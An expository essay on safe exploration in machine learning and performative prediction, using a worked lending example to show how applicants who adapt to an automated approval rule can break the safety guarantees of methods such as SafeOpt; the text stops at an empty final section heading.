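# Safe exploration when users and institutions adapt to the exploring AI

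## What does safe exploration promise, and what does it take for granted?

Safe exploration is a branch of machine learning for systems that must try new actions to learn, when some actions do harm and nobody knows beforehand exactly which ones. A safe exploration method chooses its trials so that a stated safety constraint holds during learning as well as afterward. Researchers have built such methods for robots, medical stimulation, recommender systems and, more recently, language models. Nearly all of these methods treat the boundary between safe and harmful actions as a fixed property of the environment. That is usually a reasonable assumption for a robot arm, but a much stronger one when the environment consists of people and institutions, who can notice the system and change what they do.

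Suppose a lender approves 40% of its loan applications automatically and passes the rest to its staff. Automatic approval is cheap, so the lender would like to raise the share, but it wants no more than 5% of the automatically approved loans to default. It can't tell from its records how far it can raise the share, because they show repayment only for people who received loans. To learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, the lender has to lend to some people like them and wait. If too many default, the experiment causes the damage that the 5% limit was meant to prevent.

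In the lending example, an action, x, is a share of applications to approve automatically. The constraint function, g(x), gives the harm that an action causes, here the default rate. The lender does not know this function at first. The limit, h, is the 5% that g(x) must not exceed. The safe set contains the actions that the lender has so far certified as meeting the limit. It starts with an initial safe action, the 40% share, for which the records already show an acceptable default rate.

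### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the standard example of a safe exploration method. In the paper, a reward must stay above a threshold; with the signs reversed, the same mathematics describes a harm that must stay below a limit.

At the start of each round, the system carries out an action from the safe set and observes a noisy value of g. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, then uses all measurements so far to estimate g for every action x, with an interval from l(x) to u(x) that contains the true value with high probability. Suppose that after some months at a 40% share, the interval for the lender's default rate runs from 2.6% to 3.4%.

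SafeOpt then extends this knowledge to actions that nobody has tried. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, L, which is a cap on how steeply g can change: the difference between g(x) and g(x′) is never more than L times the distance d(x, x′) between the two actions. An untested action x′ enters the safe set if some action x already in the set satisfies

u(x) + L · d(x, x′) ≤ h.

If each extra percentage point of approvals raises the default rate by at most 0.1 points, the lender can certify every share up to 56%, because 3.4 + 0.1 × 16 = 5.0. Both the top of the interval and the steepest possible slope make this calculation cautious.

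SafeOpt then chooses the next test. Among the certified actions that might be the best, or whose measurement could certify something new if favourable, it picks the one with the widest interval. For the lender this could well be 56%, the upper edge of its safe set. If the default rate there is between 3.6% and 4.4%, the safe set grows to 62%. A measurement of 4.4% to 4.8% at 62% would then extend it only to 64%, because the steps shrink as the limit gets nearer.

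Sui and colleagues proved two guarantees for SafeOpt. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses the permitted failure probability δ, every action that SafeOpt tests meets the constraint, in every round. Within a finite number of rounds, it also finds an action close to the best one that it can safely reach. This excludes any excellent action on the far side of a harmful region, because no method that moves in certified steps can get there.

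The original SafeOpt used a single function as both the objective and the constraint. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to several constraints separate from the objective. The lender needs this separation because loan volume and defaults are different quantities.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendations, using a data set of 943 viewers and 1,682 films, and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats. A comparison algorithm without a safety rule soon chose films and stimulation patterns below the threshold, while SafeOpt did so very rarely. In the film test, the algorithm could recommend only films that a viewer had already rated, and it received the recorded rating as feedback. Recommendations could not change viewers' tastes, so the test could not show what happens when they do.

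### From single actions to policies

Many decisions come in sequences, with each one changing the situation for the next. The usual formalism is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, a reward and a cost. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget. In an example from *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), a robot earns reward for getting nearer to its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. For the lender, the state could be a borrower's account, the action a change to the credit line, and the cost a missed payment. Sequences also add a difficulty that SafeOpt does not face. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*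 (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover, for which a safe patch of ground is useful only if there is a safe path to it and another away from it. The paper's algorithm therefore certifies a state only when the rover can both reach it and return.

### Promises of different strength

SafeOpt guarantees that, with high probability, the constraint holds in every deployment, meaning every period in which a fixed policy is in use. Many other methods described as safe offer weaker guarantees.

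An average guarantee lets good periods make up for bad ones. A lender whose default rate alternates between 3% and 7% meets a 5% limit on average but breaks it half the time. A cumulative-violation guarantee is stricter because it counts only the excess: a period at 7% adds two percentage points to the total, and a period at 3% subtracts nothing. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, call this total the violation regret. They cite an earlier algorithm for which it grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the bound after 100 episodes is ten times the bound after one, so the average excess allowed per episode is a tenth as large. Such a bound still allows one very bad episode near the start.

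Guaranteeing safety in every round can give very different results from guaranteeing it only on average. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. One guarantees safety in every round. The other, the baseline, guarantees it only on average and adjusts its penalty for harm in response to violations. In a test with a language model of 3 billion parameters, 43.5% of the baseline's successive policies violated the harmlessness limit. None of the every-round method's policies did, including the slightly altered copies it runs to find out how to improve. However, the every-round method improved helpfulness less, from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 under the baseline.

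In a CMDP, even an every-round guarantee usually limits only the expected cost of a policy over a whole episode, so single episodes can still go badly. Kitamura and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a moment but must not run out of battery. A limit on every step would also forbid the brief high energy use.

### Conformal prediction

Another family of guarantees needs no model of the constraint function. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to build prediction sets that contain the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose the lender predicts how much each borrower will repay, and its predictions for nine past loans were wrong by 20, 35, 40, 55, 60, 80, 95, 120 and 210 dollars. It wants a range that has at least an 80% probability of containing the true repayment on the next loan. It ranks the errors from smallest to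 largest and takes the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted miss rate and n is the number of past errors. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth error is 120 dollars, so the range is the prediction plus or minus 120 dollars.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) justifies the rule with an informal counting argument. If nothing distinguishes the new loan from the nine old ones, its unknown error is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks when all ten errors are ordered (leaving ties aside), so it is among the eight lowest with probability 8/10. For 95% coverage, the rule would require the tenth-lowest of the nine known errors, which does not exist, so the only valid range includes every possible repayment.

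The condition that nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones is called exchangeability. It means that any reordering of the cases, including the new one, has the same probability. Independent draws from one unchanging population satisfy it. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the coverage then holds whether or not the predictive model is correct, though a poor model produces wide ranges. The guarantee depends entirely on exchangeability. The 80% is also an average over past samples and new borrowers, so it is not guaranteed for any particular applicant.

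*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of reasoning into a method for safe exploration. The lender would start with its existing approval policy, which it knows to be safe, and the records gathered under it. To estimate the risk of a bolder policy, the method reweights each record by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action to the old policy's. If the old policy approved 10% of a certain kind of applicant and the new one would approve 30%, each of those approvals counts three times. The method then caps this ratio. A low cap nearly reproduces the old policy, and a high cap allows the new one. The method uses the data to find how high the cap can go before the estimated risk, plus a margin for error, exceeds the user's tolerance. The resulting guarantee limits the expected loss.

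This works because the system can calculate how its choices will differ from those in the records, and because nothing else differs. Prinster and colleagues qualify the second point in a footnote: "If we assume the environment is stationary." Reweighting can correct for approving more people of a certain kind, but not for changes the new policy causes in how those people repay or who applies.

### What the guarantees assume

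The most basic assumption in this work is that the constraint function is fixed. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the target of SafeOpt as a "fixed, but unknown" function, and the algorithm depends on the function being fixed. In each round it intersects the new interval for an action with all earlier ones, so old measurements never expire, the intervals can only narrow, and the safe set can only grow. If SafeOpt certifies an approval share as safe and the default rate at that share later rises, it has no procedure for withdrawing the certification.

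The methods also need to know how smooth the function is, and it is unclear where that knowledge would come from. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating the Lipschitz constant takes measurements, which would already have to be safe. SafeOpt's confidence intervals also depend on a bound on the function's overall complexity, which is even harder to derive from ordinary prior knowledge. Every implementation Fiedler and colleagues knew of had replaced the proper calculation of the intervals with a rule of thumb. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function with one common rule of thumb, 2,862 of the runs broke the safety limit. The function stayed fixed throughout that experiment, so the guarantees are fragile in practice even before applicants react.

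Safe exploration needs a safe starting point, because without one the first trial could be unsafe. As and colleagues suggest obtaining it from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. Conformal methods also need data that are representative of the next deployment, either as they stand or after a reweighting that the system can calculate.

These assumptions from 2015 persist in recent work. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that scales to neural networks and camera images. SOOPER runs a new, ambitious policy and tracks the cost so far. Before each step, it adds to that total a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the proposed action and then handing control to a cautious policy. If the sum would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over. With high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the budget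 in every episode. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy, and it met the constraint throughout training in all five repetitions.

The proof assumes known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward and the cost, a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics, and a cautious policy that is already safe. It also assumes that the same unknown dynamics govern every episode, which is true for tyres on a track.

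Other recent work makes fewer assumptions, but they are of the same kind. Murali and colleagues drop the complexity bound but keep the known Lipschitz constant and the safe start. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that finding such a constant is not trivial in practice. Chen and colleagues assume a starting model that meets every limit with some margin, as well as smoothness conditions on the policy. Their language-model test used fixed scoring models in place of human judges, so the standard of harmlessness could not change in response to the answers. Of all the assumptions, smoothness has received the most scrutiny. The assumption that the constraint function is fixed is usually made through the notation, where the function appears as g or f with no subscript for time or for the policy in use.

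### Three ways the limit can move

The highest share that the lender's 5% rule permits can change even if the rule stays the same, because the default rate at each share can change. These changes can have different causes, which call for different remedies.

Some changes have nothing to do with the AI. In a recession more borrowers lose their jobs, and a 56% share that used to produce 4% defaults may produce 6%. Such changes also weaken conformal methods, because data whose distribution drifts over time are no longer exchangeable, as Barber, Candès and colleagues observe in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*.

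People may also react to the policy in use. Once applicants or their brokers work out which details lead to automatic approval, they will adjust their applications, and a lender known for quick decisions will attract different applicants. The default rate could rise or fall, since speed appeals both to good customers in a hurry and to people whom other lenders have refused. Each new policy therefore changes the population to which the guarantee must apply, an effect that the theory of performative prediction describes mathematically. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that in an interactive environment, every policy update violates exchangeability, which conformal methods rely on. Exploration consists of such updates, so searching for the limit also changes where it lies.

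People may instead react to how the AI learns. A borrower who knows that the lender will use this year's repayments to set next year's credit lines has a reason to repay a small loan on time, whatever the current approval rule, to get a large one later and default on it. The lender then has accurate records of behaviour that borrowers staged for it to measure.

In principle, freezing the approval rule and announcing that no further updates will follow would separate these cases. The recession would keep raising defaults. Applicants would keep adapting to the frozen rule until they had nothing more to gain. The borrower who repaid only to influence the next update would no longer have a reason to repay.

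## How can a population that reacts to an AI be described mathematically?

Applicants who face a fixed approval rule eventually settle into behaviour that suits it, and a different rule would have led to different behaviour. Performative prediction is a theory of how behaviour depends on the rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to machine learning with an example from lending. A bank that considers an applicant likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Reactions can also make a predicted outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted and give those at high risk extra follow-up care. When the care prevents a readmission, a sound prediction looks like an error.

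The central object of the theory is the distribution map, written D(θ). θ is the set of adjustable numbers that define a policy, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data people produce after reacting to that policy. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ, but in performative prediction it varies with θ. The lender does not know how it varies, and can learn about D(θ) only by deploying θ and observing the resulting data.

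The basic theory assumes that only the deployed policy changes the data, and that the same policy always produces the same data, whatever came before it. Both assumptions are strong, and later work relaxes them. For example, *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) adds a source of drift that is independent of the policy.

Suppose the lender leaves its approval share alone for now and uses a very simple model to set its interest rate. The model is a single number θ, the predicted default rate, and a higher θ means a higher rate for every borrower. If the lender predicted no defaults and charged no premium for risk, 3% of borrowers would default. Each percentage point added to the prediction makes loans dearer and raises actual defaults by half a point:

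default rate under θ = 3% + 0.5 · θ.

### How strongly people react

Perdomo and colleagues measure a reaction by how far the data move when the policy changes, using the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is thought of as a heap of soil spread along a line, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of soil multiplied by how far it travels. If a new policy leads 10% of applicants to report 2,000 dollars more income and the rest change nothing, the distance is 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 dollars. If a default is recorded as 1 and a repayment as 0, a rise in the default rate from 3% to 4.5% moves 1.5% of borrowers by one unit, so the distance is 0.015.

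A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of policies θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖,

where W is the Wasserstein distance and the right-hand side contains the ordinary distance between the two policies. The lender's borrowers have a sensitivity of 0.5. The definition resembles the Lipschitz constant in SafeOpt, except that it caps how steeply people's behaviour can change.

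### Stable and optimal policies

The lender judges its model by a loss ℓ(z; θ), which gives the size of the error on a data point z. With squared loss, this is the squared difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the prediction. The performative risk of a policy is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Since θ affects both the prediction and the data, there are two ways to lower this risk, which *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls learning and steering. Learning fits the model to people's current behaviour, while steering changes their behaviour to make it easier to predict.

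A policy is performatively stable if it minimizes loss on the data it produces. For any group of borrowers, the single prediction with the lowest squared loss is the group's actual default rate. The lender's stable policy therefore solves θ = 3% + 0.5 · θ, which gives θ = 6%. The lender predicts 6%, sets its interest rate accordingly, and 6% of borrowers default.

A policy is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all. When borrowers default with probability m, the expected squared loss of predicting θ is m − 2mθ + θ². Putting in m = 0.03 + 0.5θ, the terms in θ² cancel and leave

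PR(θ) = 0.03 + 0.44θ.

This is lowest at θ = 0. The optimal policy predicts no defaults and charges no risk premium. The prediction is wrong, since 3% of borrowers default, but the loss is 0.030, compared with 0.056 for the stable policy, because fewer borrowers default.

The lender can check stability by fitting the best model to its own data from the current policy and seeing whether that model differs from the one in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never contradict the model. No similar check exists for optimality, because data gathered under one policy generally do not show how people would behave under another.

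The stable policy breaks the 5% limit on defaults, although any prediction up to 4% would satisfy it. This can happen because stability is defined only in terms of the loss, not the limit. By the usual standards of machine learning the policy has no fault, since its prediction is exactly right and refitting the model would change nothing.

### What repeated retraining does

Organisations usually deal with shifting data by retraining, which means repeatedly fitting a new model to the latest data and deploying it. Suppose the lender starts from old records of loans made without a risk premium, so its first model predicts a 3% default rate. Under that model 4.5% of borrowers default, so the second model predicts 4.5%, and 5.25% default. The third predicts 5.25%, and 5.63% default. With further retraining, both the prediction and the default rate approach 6%.

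The first deployment meets the limit and every later one breaks it, by a growing amount. The change from one model to the next shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to 0.75 and then 0.38. An engineer who monitored only those changes would see the system converging but miss the violations. Convergence is not evidence of safety here, because plain retraining does not use the limit and would have ended at 6% whether the limit was 10% or 2%. Constrained performative prediction builds the limit into the optimisation, and performative reinforcement learning extends the theory to sequences of decisions.

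Perdomo and colleagues proved when retraining must converge. Their condition involves two properties of the loss besides the sensitivity ε. Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature: the loss rises away from its lowest point at least as fast as a parabola of that curvature. Smoothness, β, caps how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The argument then follows a change of size Δ in the policy through one round of retraining:

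1. The data move by at most εΔ.
2. The slope of the loss changes by at most βεΔ.
3. Because the loss is curved, its lowest point moves by at most (εβ/γ)Δ.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, each round of retraining changes the policy by less than the last. The policies converge to a single stable point, and each round multiplies their distance from it by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1. For squared loss on the lender's single prediction, β and γ are both 2, so the threshold is a sensitivity of 1. The actual sensitivity is 0.5, which is why the gap to 6% halves each round.

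At or above the threshold, the guarantee no longer holds. If each added point of predicted risk raised defaults by 1.2 points instead of 0.5, the lender's predictions would go from 3% to 6.6%, 10.9% and 16.1%, and keep rising. Retraining may still converge in particular cases, but Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which it does not. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss is not strongly convex or not smooth, however weakly people react.

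They also prove that the distance between any stable policy and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L caps how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. This bound is useful when the reaction is weak. For the lender, L is 2 and the bound is 1, which allows the two predictions to differ by as much as 100 percentage points. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable policy has the highest performative risk of any policy. This happens when the sensitivity is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where retraining is still sure to converge, so it converges to the worst policy.

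### Populations with memory

Borrowers don't all respond on the day an interest rate changes. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the current policy. In one of their versions, the population moves a fixed fraction δ of the way towards its new behaviour in each period:

dₜ = (1 − δ) · dₜ₋₁ + δ · D(θₜ),

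where dₜ is the distribution in period t. With δ = 1, people react at once and the basic theory returns.

Suppose the lender's default rate has settled at 4.5% under its first model, and it now deploys the second, whose long-run default rate is 5.25%. If borrowers move a quarter of the remaining way each month, the default rate is 4.69% after one month, then 4.83%, 4.93% and 5.01%. It exceeds the limit in the fourth month, although the lender has changed nothing since the first. The policy would have passed a three-month safety trial. In the basic theory, each policy has one default rate, which a single deployment reveals. With memory, the rate also depends on how long the policy has been running and what the lender did before.

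The equilibrium in this setting is a stable pair of a policy and a distribution. The policy is the best one for the distribution, and the distribution no longer changes under the policy. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges to such a pair if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where ε now limits how strongly both the policy and the previous distribution affect the next distribution. When β and γ are equal, the upper limit on ε falls from 1 to 0.5.

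Their example shows why the condition has to be stricter. The outcome in each round is 1 + ε · (previous outcome) + ε · (current policy). Retraining sets the policy equal to the previous outcome, so the two effects together multiply every change by 2ε. At a sensitivity of ε = 0.6, changes would die out if the population had no memory, but with memory they grow by 20% a round. Slow reactions aren't always destabilising, however. The lender above would still approach 6% if it retrained every month, only more slowly.

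Brown and colleagues also simulated a population in which some groups learn of a new policy later than others. They copied the records of 18,357 borrowers into three groups, which reacted to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. At the two weaker of the three reaction levels they tried, the model became accurate long before it stopped changing. At the middle level, with ordinary retraining, the quickest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds.

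Applying any of these theorems requires knowing how sensitive the population is. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution can choose its loss function but has no clear way to verify this sensitivity, or even that the population reacts according to a fixed rule.

### When no single policy is stable, or nobody can find it

The search for self-consistent predictions is older than machine learning. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast makes it wrong, because people act on it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to it continuously. The outcome can be plotted against the forecast as a curve running from the left edge of a square to the right edge. An unbroken curve must meet the diagonal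 somewhere, and at that point the outcome equals the forecast.

That argument proves that the point exists but gives no practical way to find it. The lender could close in on it by trial and error with one number to adjust, but the search is much harder for models with many parameters. Let ρ = εβ/γ, the same factor that governs retraining. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable policy is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with many possible strategies. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for that problem and doubt that one exists. The result holds even for a squared loss and a population that reacts linearly.

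The proof uses a quadratic loss for which the best policy for a data point z is z itself. If people respond to policy x with the data point g(x), a stable policy is a solution of x = g(x). Any hard problem of the form x = T(x) can be encoded this way by making g(x) a blend of mostly x and a little T(x). The equation x = g(x) then has the same solutions as x = T(x), and the sensitivity of g is close to 1. A method that found stable policies just above the threshold would therefore solve the hard problem. Adding a penalty that makes the loss more curved can push ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

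If the response jumps, there may be no stable policy. Jumps are common because institutions often act on cutoffs. For example, a hospital might give follow-up care to a certain type of patient if the predicted chance of readmission is 50% or more. For simplicity, suppose the care always works and patients without it always return. If the model predicts 100%, everybody receives care and nobody returns, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Then nobody receives care and everybody returns, so the next model predicts 100%. Perdomo and colleagues used an abstract version of this response to show that retraining can alternate forever.

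Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by letting the learner pick its policy at random from a collection. They call such a mixture stable if its average loss is no higher than that of any single fixed policy on the data the mixture produces. Their method uses no-regret algorithms, a standard family in online learning. Regret is the learner's total loss over all rounds minus that of the best single policy in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink to zero. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes is an example when the loss is convex.

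Farina and Perdomo proved that if any no-regret algorithm runs for T rounds, a uniformly random choice among its T policies is stable up to an error equal to the algorithm's regret divided by T. The proof needs no assumption about how people react, because no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who chooses each loss after seeing the learner's policy, and a reacting population is a milder case. The algorithm limits the gap between the losses of its own policies and those of a fixed alternative on the same data. This gap also defines stability, apart from sampling noise that cancels in expectation. A version of the theorem covers populations that respond to the whole history of deployed policies.

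The hospital example shows why randomisation helps. If the hospital retrains on all its past records instead of only the latest, its predictions run 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and so on, approaching the cutoff. Half the deployments provide care, so half the patients in the combined records return, and 50% is the best single prediction. Any single policy falls on one side of the jump, where its prediction and the outcome disagree, but a mixture of policies from both sides averages their outcomes and can produce a readmission rate that matches its predictions.

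A follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gave a second explanation. For any fixed alternative policy, there is a policy that does at least as well on the data its own deployment produces, namely the alternative itself. If the loss is convex, the minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a single mixture of policies does essentially as well as every alternative at once. Farina and Perdomo used this idea to find stable mixtures with far fewer deployments, with the number needed growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. They also showed that when ρ is at most 1, the mixture their method produces can be averaged into one stable policy. Convexity is essential, because they constructed a non-convex loss for which every mixture is far from stable. The theorem therefore does not cover neural networks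 in general.

These results offer limited assurance of safety. Under the hospital's stable mixture, half the patients are readmitted. Predicting 50% every time would give everybody care and prevent every readmission. The two have nearly the same squared loss, about 0.25, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the second. Stability also describes the mixture only on average, whereas an every-round guarantee must hold for each policy the hospital draws from the mixture and each one it deployed before reaching it.

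### Accurate predictions that nobody should want

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) examines the case in which predictions influence outcomes but not people's recorded features. Predictions are calibrated if, of the cases given a 20% chance, 20% turn out that way, and likewise for other probabilities. The paper proves that a learner can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when outcomes respond to them with sudden jumps. It also shows that these predictions can still be bad, so accuracy alone does not keep an institution out of trouble.

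In his example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than predicted if the prediction is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. No single prediction therefore matches the event's actual probability. A random mixture of 50% and slightly more is stable and calibrated as closely as one likes, but it makes the outcome close to a coin toss, with a squared loss of about 0.25, the worst any policy can have. A prediction of 0% or 100% would make the outcome almost certain and reduce the loss to 0.01.

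Perdomo objects that the calibrated predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes. If the event is a loan default, the calibrated mixture also leads to defaults on about half of the lender's loans, ten times the limit. Minimising performative risk instead would not determine which policy to use, because two tie for the lowest loss: predicting 0%, under which 1% of borrowers default, and predicting 100%, under which 99% do.

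## How does a reaction break a safety guarantee?

The reactions that performative prediction describes can invalidate the proof behind a safe exploration method. An invented lending example shows how, with numbers that replace the ones used for the lender so far.

Out of every hundred loans that the lender approves automatically, the number that default is

defaults = 2 + 5a + 6x.

Here a is the share of applications approved automatically, from 0 to 1, and x is how far applicants have learned to tailor their forms to the approval rule, rather than an action as before. A higher share raises defaults because the additional borrowers are weaker, and tailoring raises them because it gets weak applications past the automatic check. The lender sets a but cannot observe x. If applicants never reacted, x would stay at 0 and defaults at a = 1 would be exactly 7 per hundred, which is the limit, so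 every share would be safe.

Fiedler and colleagues give an unusually short safety proof for LoSBO, their variant of SafeOpt, which makes it easy to see where a reaction does damage. Besides a safe start and the Lipschitz constant L, LoSBO needs a cap on measurement error. If the lender measures y defaults at share a, without error, it may certify any share a′ for which

y + L · |a′ − a| ≤ 7.

The proof has two cases. A share that the lender certified in an earlier round is safe because it was safe then. A newly certified share is safe because defaults cannot rise from the measured value faster than L allows. This guarantee holds with certainty when the assumptions are true, whereas SafeOpt's holds only with high probability. If the lender breaks the limit, at least one assumption must therefore be false.

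### An immediate reaction

Suppose applicants adapt immediately, so x = 0.5a in every round. Defaults are then 2 + 8a, and the highest safe share is 0.625.

The lender estimates its Lipschitz constant as 5 from old records, made when staff decided every application and applicants gained nothing by tailoring theirs. It tests a share of a = 0.5, measures 6 defaults, and certifies every share up to 0.7, because 6 + 5 × 0.2 = 7. At 0.7, defaults actually reach 7.6. With a constant of 8, the lender would have stopped at 0.625, the true limit.

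The measurement was correct. The assumption that failed was the cap on the slope, because the old records show how defaults change with the share when x stays put, and raising the share also raises x. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, give the general correction. If the loss changes by at most L_θ per unit of change in the policy and by at most L_z per unit of change in the data, and the population has sensitivity ε, then the slope of the performative risk is at most

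L_θ + ε · L_z.

For the lender this is 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

With the corrected constant, both steps of the proof work again. If people respond at once, and only to the current policy, each share has a single default rate, which will be the same next year. The function 2 + 8a is steeper than 2 + 5a, but it doesn't change over time either, and the lender can learn it without knowing that anyone tailors a form. An immediate reaction without memory therefore leaves the guarantee intact, as long as the smoothness bound accounts for the reaction.

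Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with a valid bound on the complexity of the function it was optimising, and no run broke the safety limit. When they set the bound too low, 1,338 runs did, although the permitted failure probability was 1%. Valid bounds are hard to derive even when nobody reacts to the system, and when people do react, the guarantee also requires a bound on their behaviour.

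Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that traffic becomes more sensitive to a forecasting app as more people use it. A bound on sensitivity estimated in a small pilot could therefore be too low after a full launch. If x jumps at a certain share because tailoring is worthwhile only above it, no Lipschitz constant is large enough.

Old data are also least informative at the shares the lender has not yet tried, where it most needs them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) discusses AI systems deployed among people who adapt to them. It defines a "train-test-deploy gap" between performance on historical data and performance in use, and warns that stronger policies may cause larger shifts. In the lending example, the gap is 3a defaults, so it is small at the cautious shares where the lender begins and grows as the lender explores higher ones.

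Jagadeesan and colleagues also found a way to learn faster. After each deployment, their learner receives a sample of the data, not just a single score, so it can calculate how any other policy would have performed on that sample. It then has to be cautious only about how people would react to the other policy. This would help a traffic app more than a lender, which never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

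### A slow reaction

Adapting often takes time. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who needs months to build up a credit history that suits a newly published classifier. Suppose x now closes only 2% of its gap to 0.5a each round. This is the gradual response that Brown and colleagues studied, with δ = 0.02. If the lender keeps the same share long enough, defaults still settle at 2 + 8a, so 0.625 is still the highest share it can use permanently.

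When the lender tests a = 0.5, however, x is still 0, so the lender measures 4.5 defaults instead of 6. Even with the correct constant of 8, it can certify every share up to 0.81, where defaults would eventually reach 8.5. If it then tests 0.8, it measures little more than 6 defaults and can extend the certified range past 0.9. Including the reaction in the smoothness bound no longer helps, because the lender applies the bound to a measurement taken before people have reacted.

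The lender moves to a = 0.9. So few rounds have passed that x is still close to 0, and the first reading is 6.5. After t rounds at this share, defaults are

9.2 − 2.7 · 0.98ᵗ.

They stand at 6.99 after ten rounds, pass the limit after eleven, and settle at 9.2.

This time the proof fails at its other step, the assumption that a share that was once safe stays safe. The share of 0.9 met the limit when the lender certified it, and the reading of 6.5 was accurate then, but it is now out of date. Collecting more data does not solve the problem if the lender weights old and new readings equally. The average of all its readings at 0.9 takes 22 rounds to pass 7, and by then the current figure is already 7.5.

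Expired readings can also make a learner too cautious. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that fixed constraints can become unsafe or overly conservative as conditions change. If the lender spent a long time at a low share and applicants lost the habit of tailoring, it would still avoid shares that had become safe again because of its worst old readings.

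Conformal methods run into the same difficulty, because even under a frozen policy the data become exchangeable only once x has settled.

The formula 2 + 5a + 6x never changes in this example. The lender's mistake is to treat defaults as a function of a alone. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a population with memory as a Markov decision process in which the state is the current population and the action is the model deployed. A lender that could observe the state, x, would again have a fixed function to learn, but it would be a function of both a and x.

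The lender might instead infer x from its own past actions. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (2026) studies learners whose actions move a hidden state. If the hidden dynamics are stable, the influence of old actions fades geometrically, so a limited window of recent actions gives a good approximation. Ignoring everything older than n rounds can misstate defaults by up to 3 · 0.98ⁿ, so the lender would need a long window of 169 rounds to guarantee an error below 0.1. It would also have to know how fast applicants learn.

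A simpler remedy is to keep deploying the same model until the population has nearly settled, and only then fit a new one. Brown and colleagues analyse this form of retraining. If the lender retrained this way at a = 0.5, its reading would rise from 4.5 towards 6, and it could again use a constant of 8 to certify shares up to 0.625. How long it must wait depends on how fast the population reacts, which it does not know in advance.

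### Losing the safe fallback

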